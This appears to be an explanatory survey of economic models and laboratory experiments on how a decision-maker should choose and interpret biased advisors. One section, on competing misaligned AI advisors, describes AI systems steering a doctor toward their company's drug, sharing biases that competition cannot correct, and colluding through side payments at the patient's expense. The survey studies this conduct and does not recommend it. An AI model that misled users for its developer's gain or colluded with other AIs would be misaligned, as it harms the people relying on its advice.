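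The experts' bias matters when the decision-maker can hire two of them. Gerardi and Yariv show that, for a large class of research costs, she does best to consult them one after the other. If the first finding is unfavourable, she abandons the project. If it is favourable, she asks the second expert, and continues only if he agrees. Both experts should be extreme opponents of her leaning, who mind dropping a great project but not continuing an inferior one.

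Under this procedure, a great project continues only if both experts judge it correctly, while an inferior one is stopped if either does. Each expert's accuracy is therefore more likely to decide the outcome when the project is great, so an expert who cares only about great projects has the most reason to work. With one of the cost functions that satisfy the model's conditions, two extreme opponents of the decision-maker's leaning are right 72% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% and 72% for two extreme supporters and 75% for a lone expert. If she minds continuing an inferior project one and a half times as much as dropping a great one, she does better with the two opponents than with the lone expert, and worse with the two supporters.

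This result has limits. If the decision-maker's leaning is too strong, even two favourable findings won't change her mind, and she should hire nobody. If the project is not equally likely to be great or inferior, a lone expert's bias matters again, but the best expert may share her leaning. When the project is probably inferior, the expert who works hardest is the one who cares only about not continuing an inferior project.

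When evidence is verifiable, a conformist's competence has both benefits and drawbacks for the decision-maker. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, study a leader who sets a policy at any level, and an advisor who wants it closer to the status quo than she does. The status quo is also what she would choose without advice, so the advisor is a conformist. He can show her his finding or keep quiet, and showing it earns him a reward, such as a promotion.

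The leader gives more weight to a more competent advisor's finding and moves the policy further in response. A competent advisor who wants little change therefore has more to lose by showing her evidence for a large change. Suppose he wants no change at all, the right policy follows a bell curve with variance 1 around the status quo, and the reward is worth 0.5 to him. If his finding is almost perfectly accurate, he shows it 52% of the time and lowers the leader's expected loss by 0.081. If it contains a random error with variance 1, he shows it 68% of the time and lowers her expected loss by 0.099, so she is better off with the less competent advisor.

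Requiring the advisor to disclose everything would help if his information were fixed. But Denisenko and colleagues find that if he can choose whether to investigate, the rule leads more competent advisors not to. In that case, the leader should impose it only on relatively incompetent advisors. Denisenko and colleagues leave the comparison of advisors with different political leanings to a companion paper, but their model suggests that a leader who has to rely on a conformist should not assume that a better-informed one will tell her more.

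### The conditions side by side

| Model | Who decides | What the decision-maker sees | What information costs the advisor | Which advisor is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Reiche, informed advisor | Decision-maker | A recommendation | Nothing, or very little for fine detail | Of the two, the conformist if the distribution is single-peaked, the contrarian if it is bimodal |
| Evans and Reiche, coarse information | Decision-maker | A recommendation | He has to acquire it, and can get only rough information | Of the two, the contrarian |
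| Evans and Reiche, verifiable information | Decision-maker | The evidence, unless he hides it | The result does not depend on a cost | Of the two, the contrarian |
| Dur and Swank, unverifiable information | Decision-maker | A recommendation | Effort, which she can't observe | One who shares her leaning less strongly, or her ally if she has no leaning |
| Dur and Swank, verifiable information | Decision-maker | The evidence, unless he hides it | Effort, which she can't observe | A strong opponent of her leaning |
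| Ilinov and colleagues | Either | His choice or recommendation | More for a larger reduction in his uncertainty | One who shares her leaning but is less sure |
| Gerardi and Yariv, one expert, even odds | Decision-maker | The finding, but not the effort | More for greater accuracy | Any, unless her leaning is too strong |
| Gerardi and Yariv, two experts, even odds | Decision-maker | The findings, but not the effort | More for greater accuracy | Two extreme opponents of her leaning, consulted in turn |

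A conformist is the better choice only when the advisor can learn the facts in detail with little or no effort, cannot prove them, and is advising on a project that will probably turn out much as expected. In the table's other cases where direction matters, the decision-maker does better with someone less attached to her leaning than she is, and the models differ mainly on how much less. A small difference is best if she has to take the advisor's word, but she can gain from a large one if he can prove what he finds or if she sees the findings of two experts.

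A decision-maker usually knows whether she can check an advisor's evidence, so she can act on that distinction. The shape of the distribution is harder to use, because she would need to know how likely a disaster is compared with a mild disappointment, which is often what she is asking the advisor.

### Officials biased for or against the people they deal with

Many officials investigate individual cases, and their biases concern the people in those cases, whom the literature calls clients. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that such officials should be biased, sometimes in favour of their clients and sometimes against them. There is no prior leaning in the model, because each client is as likely to deserve a benefit as not. The official's superior sees whatever the official finds, so bias affects only how hard the official works.

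An official who cares about clients will investigate carefully if doing so helps them. Heart surgery is the clearest case in the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*. Patients want an operation only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them wants an accurate diagnosis. By contrast, people who have cheated on their taxes gain more from avoiding an investigation than honest people do. Accuracy hurts taxpayers on average, so a sympathetic inspector has little reason to be accurate, and a hostile one works harder.

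Complaints strengthen the case for a hostile officer. A driver will appeal against a fine she doesn't deserve, but she won't report an officer who wrongly lets her off. Suppose appeals correct 40% of wrongful fines, while spot checks catch 10% of wrongful escapes. A more careful officer spares innocent drivers fines that would have stood 60% of the time, but he also catches guilty drivers whose escapes would have stood 90% of the time. If avoiding a fine is worth the same to every driver, careful work makes drivers worse off on average, so an officer who is hostile to them has more reason to be careful.

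Medical tests, visas and welfare payments fall between these extremes, because everyone wants them but deserving clients value them more. A sympathetic official is better if the benefit is worth much more to those who deserve it, if clients are bad at recognising mistakes, or if mistakes are expensive to check. The draft therefore argues for sympathetic doctors, whose patients often can't judge a diagnosis, and for less sympathetic immigration and benefits officers.

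The supporting evidence is suggestive at best. The draft cites a survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while 9% said the same of their obligation to taxpayers. For police officers, it relies mostly on ethnographic accounts of their suspicion and isolation from the public. This evidence matches the biases that are best in the model, but it doesn't show that officials with those biases make better decisions than others would.

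An employer may also be unable to tell which applicants have the bias she wants. Prendergast finds that when applicants' preferences vary enough, the job attracts the people she most wants and those she least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. Someone who strongly disagrees with a rule restricting welfare may take a job enforcing it to undermine it, even for lower pay. Higher wages give each official a stronger reason to work, but they also attract people who care little about the job, so total effort can fall.

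## Consulting advisors with opposed biases

A decision-maker with no ally to ask can sometimes do almost as well by asking two advisors with opposite biases. Whether this works depends mostly on what each advisor knows and whether either could expose the other's lies.

### Two opinions on one survey

In the four-grade example, the pro-A engineer recommends route B only on grade 4, and the anti-A engineer recommends route A only on grade 1. Suppose the mayor consults both engineers about the same survey. If both say "A", she knows the grade was 1, and if both say "B", it was 4. On grades 2 and 3, each recommends the route he favours. The table gives her chance of choosing the better route.

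| Mayor's prior for A | Pro-A alone | Neutral alone | Anti-A alone | Opposed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 72.5% | 70% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 0.50 | 65% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 70% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

A mayor who already knows which way she leans gains nothing from the pair, because the engineer who shares her leaning would do just as well alone. The pair helps if she must appoint her advisors before she knows which way she will lean, perhaps because traffic figures are due next month. If she is equally likely to end up at 0.65 or 0.35, she averages about 69% with the pro-A engineer, 70% with the neutral engineer and 72.5% with the pair.

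The two opposed engineers do badly when the decision-maker has an even prior. She then needs to know whether the survey favours A or B, and when they disagree, she learns only that it was not decisive. The neutral engineer's advice tells her which option the survey favours, because his recommendation changes between grades 2 and 3.

Opposition also doesn't help much if each engineer has his own independent survey. With a prior of 0.65, an opposed pair then gives her 73.7%, less than two pro-A engineers or two neutral ones would.

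### When one expert can contradict another

The engineers in that example follow fixed rules. A strategic advisor also considers what the other advisor will say, and this can make opposed advisors far more useful.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model of decisions about quantities. Both experts know the right number exactly, and the second hears the first's advice before giving his own. Krishna and Morgan found that if both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better for the decision-maker than consulting only the less biased one. If their biases are opposed, and not both extreme, she does better by consulting both.

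Suppose the mayor must set a budget between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely to be right. One engineer, the spender, wants 0.1 more than the right amount, and another, the saver, wants 0.1 less. If she consulted only one of them, her expected loss would be about 0.031.

The decision-maker asks the spender to name a budget, then asks the saver whether he agrees. If he does, she adopts the spender's figure. If he objects, she adopts his figure only if it is at least 0.2 lower. Suppose the right budget is 0.6 and the spender names it. The saver would like 0.5, but he can only get 0.4 or less, which is no better for him than 0.6, so he agrees. If the spender had said 0.65, the saver would have asked for 0.45, which is closer to what he wants. If the spender had said 0.7 or more, the saver would have asked for 0.5 and got it. Any exaggeration would leave the spender with a budget below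 0.6, so he tells the truth.

The mayor has good reason to take the saver's request for a large cut seriously. He would gain nothing from a large cut if the spender had been honest, so his request suggests that the spender lied. She ignores a request for a small cut because the saver would benefit from one whether or not the spender lied.

The arrangement fails for budgets below 0.2, because a cut of 0.2 would take them below zero. In that range the spender says only "below 0.2", and the mayor chooses 0.1. Her expected loss is about 0.0007, less than a fortieth of her loss with either engineer alone. The saver never objects, so someone watching the meetings might think the mayor could do without him.

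Replacing the saver with a second spender would not help the mayor. If the right budget is 0.6 and the first spender says 0.65, the second is pleased with that figure and has no reason to correct him. Krishna and Morgan's result about experts with the same bias depends on the experts speaking in turn, which lets the second match the first's exaggeration. The mayor could keep two spenders honest by having them submit sealed figures and always adopting the lower one, since neither could raise the budget by exaggerating alone.

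Krishna and Morgan proved that two opposed experts who each speak once cannot reveal everything, but can if the first is allowed a rebuttal. In the budget example, the spender could start by naming any figure of 0.5 or more, or by saying only "below 0.5". If the spender said "below 0.5", the saver would name the figure, and the spender could reply by demanding an increase of at least 0.2. Low budgets leave plenty of room for an increase, so the saver would not risk understating them. The mayor could then learn the right budget exactly.

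These results require both experts to know the answer precisely and the mayor to know how biased each of them is. In the example, she sets the minimum cut at exactly twice the saver's bias, because a smaller cut would lead him to object to honest figures and a larger one would let the spender get away with small exaggerations.

### What checkable evidence adds

The mayor needs to know much less if the experts can prove what they say. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sceptical and knows what each party wants and what evidence that party has.

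Suppose the mayor knows that the pro-A engineer has the survey and can show it to her or withhold it. He would show her grade 1, so if he shows nothing, she can rule that grade out. Grade 2 is then the best result he could be hiding, so he would show that too. The same reasoning applies to grade 3. She therefore treats silence as grade 4, so he cannot hide anything from her.

A more trusting mayor would take his silence to mean there was no survey. With a prior of 0.65, she would then always choose A and be right 65% of the time. If the anti-A engineer has the same survey, he will show her grade 4 whenever it comes up, and she will be right 72.5% of the time. She does not have to know that either engineer is biased, because for any result, one of them wants her to see it.

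Competition between advisors can replace the decision-maker's scepticism only if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed on the point at issue. The two engineers may disagree about the route but both want the city to build a tram. Neither would volunteer evidence that the city should build nothing, so a trusting mayor would never hear it.

### One investigator or two advocates

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. If someone has to look for it, a decision-maker has another reason to employ two people with opposed interests, even if neither starts out biased. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates* that the decision-maker can create this opposition through pay.

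Suppose the mayor has a plan for the tram line and might lengthen the line, shorten it or keep the plan as it is. There may be evidence for a longer line and, separately, for a shorter one. Looking for either kind costs an engineer 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. The mayor keeps the plan if she sees neither kind of evidence, or if she sees both, because they cancel out. She can tie an engineer's pay to her decision but not to his effort or the evidence.

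She cannot pay one engineer for leaving the plan unchanged, because he could earn that money by doing nothing. So she offers him a bonus if she changes the plan. If he investigates only one side, he earns it 30% of the time. If he investigates both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he found in the first. To make the second search worthwhile for him, the bonus must be about 8.3, and he then expects to earn 3.5 for work that costs him 2.

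If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough to make him do both. He would have a 50% chance of a changed plan whether he searched once or twice, so the second search would be wasted effort. The problem is worse if he can do the searches one after the other, because once he has found something, looking further could only lose him his bonus, so he should stop.

Now suppose the mayor hires two advocates and pays each one only if she changes the plan in the direction he argues for. The advocate for a longer line earns his bonus if he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about 4.8 covers his costs, and he cannot earn it without searching. He can still lose the bonus if his opponent finds evidence, but no longer because of evidence he finds himself.

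| Arrangement | Chance of a bonus | Bonus needed | Expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, all evidence public | 42% | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| One engineer who can hide evidence | 51% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Two advocates | 21% each | 4.8 each | 2.0 |

The arrangement in the middle row leads to worse decisions, though it looks cheap. In 9% of cases, the engineer finds evidence on both sides and hides half of it, and the mayor changes a plan she should have kept. With two advocates, each side's evidence comes out because someone is paid to present it.

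Advocates are useful here because the mayor cannot reward each piece of evidence separately. With separate rewards, one engineer would have an incentive to look for evidence on both sides. The argument applies naturally to courts, where a prosecutor's career may depend on the verdicts he wins, and a verdict does not show how thoroughly he looked for evidence of innocence.

### When each advisor knows only part of the answer

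The spender and the saver could check each other's advice because both knew the right budget. Advisors who each know something different cannot do this, and adding an advisor may make an existing one less honest.

In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an aligned advisor, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The advisors can communicate only through cheap talk, and the leader pays a fee for each one she consults.

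To illustrate the model, suppose the right budget equals the share of residents who would use the tram, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The mayor has asked one randomly chosen resident whether they would use the tram. Each advisor has asked another and can report "yes" or "no". After n answers, of which s are "yes", her best estimate of the share is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

One changed answer therefore moves her estimate by 1/(n + 2). An advisor who wants a budget b higher than she does, and has heard "no", gains by reporting "yes" only if this raises the budget by less than 2b. Otherwise the lie takes it so far past his target that he would do better to tell the truth. He is therefore honest as long as

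b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

The limit falls from 0.125 with one advisor (n = 2) to 0.1 with two equally good advisors (n = 3). The more the mayor knows from other sources, the less any single report influences her, and the safer it is for an advisor to exaggerate.

Suppose the aligned advisor has a bias of 0.05 but mishears his resident 10% of the time, while the other advisor always hears correctly. If fees are small, Migrow and colleagues' conditions imply the following odd pattern of choices.

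| Bias of the better-informed advisor | Whom the mayor should consult | Expected loss, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.05 and 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| Between 0.110 and 0.125 | Only the better-informed advisor | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | Only the aligned advisor | 0.047 |

As the better-informed advisor becomes more biased, the mayor first dismisses the aligned advisor, because keeping him would lead the better-informed one to lie, and she values the better-informed one's report more. Once the better-informed advisor's bias passes 0.125, he would lie even if he were her only advisor, so she dismisses him and rehires the aligned one.

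Opposed biases do not solve the problem in this model. The size of each advisor's bias matters but its direction does not, so a saver disrupts a spender's honesty as much as another spender would. Neither advisor can tell when the other is lying, because he does not know what the other's resident said.

The pattern is less abrupt if advisors can be partly honest. Migrow and colleagues find that when fees are low enough, the mayor can keep both advisors a little longer if the aligned one sometimes reports "yes" after hearing "no". She then gives less weight to his report and more to the better-informed advisor's, which keeps the better-informed advisor honest. As that advisor's bias grows further, she should still eventually rely on him alone.

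The paper uses the model to interpret changes of government. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, despite disagreeing with him over Iraq. Boris Johnson instead chose a political ally, Dominic Cummings, as his most senior advisor, although Cummings had less policy experience than career officials. The paper suggests that Cummings's presence discouraged others from giving honest advice. Many other things could explain that episode, including his combative manner, which the paper also mentions.

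### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

If advisors can prove what they know, adding a second advisor no longer tempts the first to lie, but it can still affect how much the first chooses to reveal.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines advisors who may have verifiable evidence. Each wants to push the decision-maker's belief as far as possible in one direction, and each has an independent source. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, adding a second advisor does not change what the first one shows, and the decision-maker benefits from hearing both.

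Showing evidence often costs something, though. A company in a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort through its documents, and what it discloses may help its competitors. If the pro-A engineer faces a cost like this, he will show only evidence strong enough to make up for it. Even when his evidence is barely strong enough, he must therefore be more confident in A than the mayor would be if he said nothing.

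He also expects further information to bring her closer to his own view, as Kartik and colleagues proved in their earlier work. So he expects the anti-A engineer's evidence, on average, to undo some of the damage from his own silence. This makes silence more attractive to him, and he shows less evidence.

The effect reverses if the engineer can be penalized for hiding evidence. American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. An engineer who risks such a penalty will hide evidence only if his silence leaves the mayor noticeably more confident in A than he is. He then expects other evidence, such as a second advisor's, to lower her confidence, so he gains less from hiding and shows more. A second advisor therefore helps the mayor both by bringing his own evidence and by leading the first to show more of his.

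When showing evidence lowers an advisor's payoff, a second advisor can do more harm than good, even if he has the opposite bias. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the two routes are equally likely to be better, and each engineer has evidence 80% of the time. Of that evidence, 30% is conclusive, and the rest is right 70% of the time. Showing it lowers his payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the mayor's belief from 0 to 1 is worth 1.

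If the pro-A engineer is her only advisor, he shows her both conclusive and merely favourable evidence for A. Favourable evidence would raise her belief to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 to him after the cost. If he hid it, her belief would be about 0.307. When she also consults an anti-A engineer who shows her only conclusive evidence for B, the pro-A engineer can expect her belief to average about 0.341 if he says nothing. This is slightly more than the 0.34 he would get from showing his favourable evidence, so he stops showing evidence that is merely favourable.

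When the cost of showing evidence is 0.36, the only equilibrium with both engineers is one in which each shows only conclusive evidence. The mayor's expected loss, measured as the squared distance between her estimate and the truth, is then 0.190. With either engineer alone, it could be as low as 0.186. Reducing the cost does not necessarily help her, because at a cost of 0.38 there is an equilibrium in which she does as well with two engineers as she could with one.

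The two advisors want opposite things, so neither is leaving the work to the other. The same effects occur, in the same directions, when the advisors share a bias.

Opposition does matter if the two engineers might hold the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues prove that opposed advisors then show less than each would alone, even when showing is free. If both say nothing, the mayor has to consider that the anti-A engineer may be hiding good news about A, so the pro-A engineer's silence looks less suspicious. Two advisors with the same bias show more than either would alone. Milgrom and Roberts avoid this problem because their trusting decision-maker hears from two parties who certainly have the evidence, so one of them always produces it.

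### Several misaligned AI advisors

Most people seeking AI advice can choose between several companies' products, but none of those companies wants exactly what the user wants. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between such systems can benefit a user as much as a perfectly aligned system would.

Their condition concerns the group of AIs and not any single member. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff when she takes action a and the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of AI number i, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and some constant c, must exist such that for every action and every state of the facts,

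|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs must be within ε of the user's payoff, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the AIs' payoffs is called their convex hull. The user does not need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium between the AIs, the user's payoff is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. This bound holds for a user who tests all the AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best. It also holds for a user who consults them all, provided an aligned AI could have taught her the best action.

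They motivate the condition with a doctor whose AI advisors come from drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and every patient needs one of their two drugs. Each AI values the patient's health as the doctor does, but gains an extra 0.2 if she prescribes its company's drug. Since she always prescribes one or the other, the average of the two AIs' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus a constant 0.1, so ε is 0.

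If the doctor's current AI steers too many patients to drug 1, the two AIs' total payoff is lower than it would be with honest advice, so at least one of them is worse off. That AI can start giving honest advice, and the doctor will switch to it. Therefore, no arrangement that serves her worse than honest advice can last, although either AI on its own would have misled her.

Competition cannot remove a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose some patients would be better off with no drug, and both AIs gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes anything, so every weighted average of their payoffs includes that 0.2. The best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.2. Neither AI would tell her to leave a patient untreated if a drug would do only 0.1 of harm, and neither would gain by correcting the other.

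The AIs might also collude. The theorem is about whether a single AI would gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same, so it does not cover deals between them. In the two-drug example, the AIs could not gain from a deal, because honest advice already makes their combined payoff as large as possible. But suppose company 1 gains only 0.05 from a prescription for its drug, while company 2 gains 0.45. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 still satisfy the condition exactly. If a patient would do 0.1 better on drug 1, switching her to drug 2 would lower the payoff of company 1's AI by 0.15 and raise that of company 2's AI by 0.35. Company 2 could pay company 1 0.2 to accept the switch, and both would gain while the patient would be 0.1 worse off.

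The theorem also requires the AIs to commit to a way of answering before the user chooses how to use them. Collina and colleagues argue that this fits current systems, which companies train at great expense and then deploy with fixed weights. They accept that a cheap-talk model may suit future AIs that change during use. The user must also know how each AI behaves and interpret its answers correctly. Unlike Migrow and colleagues' advisors, each AI could give the advice that another withholds, because all the AIs see the same information.

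The experiments mostly test whether the condition is plausible. In one, the researchers had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's values. They reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The average squared error of the best weighted combination of copies was about 52% lower than the best single copy's. Another experiment used film ratings, with the average rating from real people as the target. The reduction there was about 71%, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single AI.

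This is encouraging, but the experiments measure the average error, while the theorem's condition limits the largest error over all actions and facts. A strategic AI could exploit a rare case where the error is large. Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition in small games with at most five or six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI usually helped her considerably.

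Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also arise by accident if developers aim at the user's values and miss in random directions. By their formula, with only two actions and two possible states of the world, 254 AIs with independent errors would be enough for a 95% chance of getting ε down to 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but companies that train on similar data with similar methods are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and adding more of their models would not average those out.

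## Laboratory experiments on biased advice

The models assume that advisors say whatever serves them best, that decision-makers allow for this, and that decision-makers can work out whom to ask. Researchers have tested these assumptions by paying people, mostly students, to act as advisors and decision-makers.

The payments give each participant a bias. An advisor who earns more when the other player picks option A wants her to pick A, and the experimenter knows exactly how strongly. Outside a laboratory nobody knows the strength of an advisor's bias, so the experiments are good tests of whether people draw the right inferences from biased advice. They are much weaker evidence of how a mayor would appoint an engineer, who has a career to protect and may have to work with her again. The advisors in the experiments below are also given their information without having to work for it, so these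 experiments don't test Che and Kartik's claim that disagreement makes an advisor work harder.

### Advisors who reveal more than they should

In Crawford and Sobel's model of decisions about quantities, an advisor conveys less information the further his preferences are from the decision-maker's. Laboratory experiments support this prediction, but advisors in them also convey more than the model predicts. Cai and Wang (2006) report both patterns in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Their advisors' messages were more informative than in the model's most informative equilibrium, and decision-makers relied on them more than they would in that equilibrium. Average payoffs were still very close to the predicted ones.

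One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose the right number is between 0 and 1, and the advisor wants the decision-maker to choose a number 0.1 too high. A naive advisor reports the truth, and a naive decision-maker believes him. An advisor who expects her to believe him adds 0.1 to the truth, and a decision-maker who expects this subtracts 0.1 from his report. An advisor who expects her to subtract 0.1 adds 0.2.

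An advisor and a decision-maker who don't reason all the way to equilibrium can communicate better than a pair who do. If the advisor adds 0.1 to the right number and the decision-maker subtracts 0.1, she learns the right number whenever it is below 0.9, and her expected loss is less than 0.0001. In the best equilibrium, her expected loss is about 0.031. Even if the advisor is a step ahead and adds 0.2 while she subtracts 0.1, her expected loss is just under 0.01.

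*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, who each played a game with five possible states of the world and a simplified version with three. It also sorts the participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think.

This extra honesty may not last. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisors sent messages to one decision-maker at the same time, and neither the decision-maker nor the rival advisor knew what each advisor wanted. The advisors exaggerated from the start and did so more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. The spender and the saver in the budget example kept each other honest only when the mayor knew both biases exactly, which the decision-makers in this experiment did not. Because the experiment combined rival advisors with hidden preferences,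 it doesn't show which of the two caused the breakdown.

### How far listeners discount a biased recommendation

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested advice about separate options, a situation closer to the mayor's choice of route. They recruited 80 Indiana University undergraduates for four sessions, each with ten advisors and ten decision-makers.

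In one game, an advisor knows which of two projects, A or B, is good. The good project normally pays the decision-maker $10 and the bad one pays her nothing. She can instead take a sure sum, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and only she knows the amount. The advisor recommends A or B and earns a commission if she takes either project, but nothing if she takes the sure sum. So even an advisor who earns the same commission on both projects wants her to choose one of them when the sure sum would be better for her.

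Every participant played ten rounds of each of four versions of the game, with a different partner every round. In the first version, the advisor earned $8 from either project. In the second, he earned $10 from A and $5 from B, and the decision-maker knew it. In the third, half the advisors had the equal commissions and half the unequal ones, and the decision-maker couldn't tell which kind of advisor she had. In the fourth, commissions were equal again, but B paid the decision-maker only $5 when it was the good project, so she leaned towards A.

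The table covers the last five rounds of each version. The figures in brackets, calculated from Chung and Harbaugh's formula, are how often a decision-maker should have accepted if she had known how often advisors lied and cared only about her average earnings.

| Version | Advisor recommended A when B was good | Advisor recommended B when A was good | Decision-maker accepted A | Decision-maker accepted B |
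|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal commissions | 11% | 10% | 81% (89%) | 76% (90%) |
| Higher commission on A | 41% | 13% | 45% (68%) | 77% (82%) |
| Commissions unknown | 33% | 35% | 52% (66%) | 72% (66%) |
| Equal commissions, A worth more to her | 62% | 3% | 58% (61%) | 45% (46%) |

When A paid the advisor more, decision-makers were right to distrust a recommendation of A, but they distrusted it too much. Given how often advisors lied, a recommended A was good 68% of the time and so worth $6.80 on average. A decision-maker should have taken it whenever her sure sum was lower than that, but she took it only 45% of the time. Participants accepted too rarely in most versions, perhaps because they disliked risk, but the gap of 23 percentage points between these figures is the widest in the table. Chung and Harbaugh suggest that decision-makers underestimated how much a biased advisor can still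 tell them.

A recommendation of B, against the advisor's commission, persuaded decision-makers much more often. But they accepted it no more often than they accepted B from an advisor with equal commissions (77% versus 76%). This is only weak evidence against the theory. An advisor with equal commissions had no reason to lie in this game, so his recommendation was already nearly as reliable as it could be. In the four-grade example, a recommendation against an engineer's bias carried extra weight because only strong evidence could prompt it. Chung and Harbaugh's experiment did not test that mechanism, because all of its advisors knew the answer for certain.

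Advisors with the higher commission on A recommended it in 41% of the cases in which B was good. If they had cared only about money, they would have recommended A every time, and their advice would have been worthless. Honesty varied widely among the 40 advisors. When, in theory, they had a reason to lie, 7 lied at least 80% of the time, 8 lied less than 20% of the time, and the other 25 fell in between. An advisor who lied 10 percentage points more often earned about 40 cents more, by benefiting from the trust that honest advisors had created.

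The decision-makers earned $27.42 on average. They would have earned $20 by ignoring all advice, $30.06 by responding perfectly to the advice they got, and $37.50 if every advisor had been honest. They therefore got about three quarters of the available benefit from advice that was often false, and they lost more to dishonesty than to their own errors.

### Advisors who avoid looking biased

The third version tested Morris's argument that an honest advisor may avoid the recommendation a biased one would make. In this version, the honest advisor risked his commission rather than his future influence, because a suspicious decision-maker would take the sure sum.

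Advisors with equal commissions recommended B in 51% of the cases in which A was good if decision-makers didn't know the commissions were equal, compared with 10% if they did. Over the ten rounds, the advisors learned the advantage of recommending B even when A was good.

Decision-makers understood that a biased advisor pushes A, but apparently not that an unbiased one may push B to distance himself from A. They accepted B 72% of the time when they should have accepted it 66% of the time, and it is the only recommendation in the table that they trusted too much. Chung and Harbaugh are cautious about this result because their sample was too small to reliably detect a modest drop in trust.

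In the fourth version, the advisor earned the same from A and B, but the decision-maker was known to favour A. When B was good, he falsely recommended A 62% of the time, since she was more likely to accept it. He almost never falsely recommended B. Removing an advisor's bias therefore may not make his advice neutral, because an advisor who gains from having his advice accepted may act like a conformist even if he has no preference between the options.

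All these comparisons should be read with caution. Participants in a session learn from one another, so Chung and Harbaugh treated each session as a single observation, which left them with four. Their rank test therefore could not produce a p-value below one in sixteen, even when all four sessions agreed. The advisors' lying rates did move in the predicted direction in every session. Everyone also played the versions in the same order, so some of the changes could reflect practice. Advisors with the higher commission on A lied more when the decision-maker was unsure of that commission (56% against 41%), as theory predicts, but they had also just played ten rounds in which they could have learned that lying earned them more.

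Chung and Harbaugh contrast their findings with those of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), whose participants discounted the advice of openly biased advisors too little. Advisors in that experiment also lied more when their bias was disclosed, perhaps because they felt that lying was more acceptable once the listener had been warned. Listeners in both experiments made some allowance for a known bias but erred in opposite directions, so the results don't support a general claim that people trust biased advice too much or too little.

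### Choosing between two biased sources

A decision-maker who can interpret biased advice may still ask the wrong person for it. Charness and colleagues studied how people choose an advisor, using 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The figures here come from their 2018 draft.

Each participant saw an urn of 20 green and orange balls and earned $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. The mix of balls set her initial belief, which varied from 70% to 80% in favour of one colour. Before guessing, she chose one of two computerised advisors with opposite biases, and she could read exactly how often each advisor would give each message.

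In half of the main problems, the advisors sometimes gave false reports. The advisor biased towards green always said "green" when the ball was green, but also said it 30% of the time when the ball was orange. The advisor biased towards orange made the same kind of mistake about green balls. Suppose 70% of the balls are green, so a participant leans towards green. The green-biased advisor would mislead her on 9% of balls (30% of the 30% that are orange), and the orange-biased advisor on 21% (30% of the 70% that are green). She should choose the advisor who shares her leaning, because following his advice would make her right 91% of the time instead of 79%.

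In the other half, the advisors never said anything false but sometimes said nothing. The one biased towards orange revealed 70% of orange balls and 30% of green ones, and the one biased towards green revealed 30% of orange balls and 70% of green ones. This reverses the ranking of the advisors. When the advisor biased towards orange is silent, the decision-maker guesses green, and she is wrong only on the 30% of orange balls that he doesn't reveal. She is therefore right 91% of the time with him, compared with 79% with the other advisor.

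She would correctly guess green even if she read nothing into the silence. This matters because people tend to read too little into silence. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2015) in which participants were not sceptical enough of others who failed to disclose information.

When advisors could give false reports, the better advisor was the one who shared the participant's leaning, and participants chose that advisor 64% of the time. When advisors could stay silent but not lie, the other advisor was better, and participants chose correctly 52% of the time. They therefore chose the like-minded advisor 64% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second, where perfect choices would have given 100% and 0%. Participants had understood the task, since they chose correctly 89% of the time in two control problems where both advisors had the same bias and one was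 plainly more informative.

The averages combine participants who followed different rules. Charness and colleagues matched 70% of participants to one of four rules, counting a match when at least ten of a person's twelve choices fit the rule. Only about 8% of simulated participants choosing at random would have matched any of the four.

| Rule | Share of matched participants | Share of the possible improvement in guessing that they achieved |
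|---|---|---|
| Choose the more useful advisor | 35% | 91% |
| Always choose the advisor who shares one's leaning | 35% | 43–48% |
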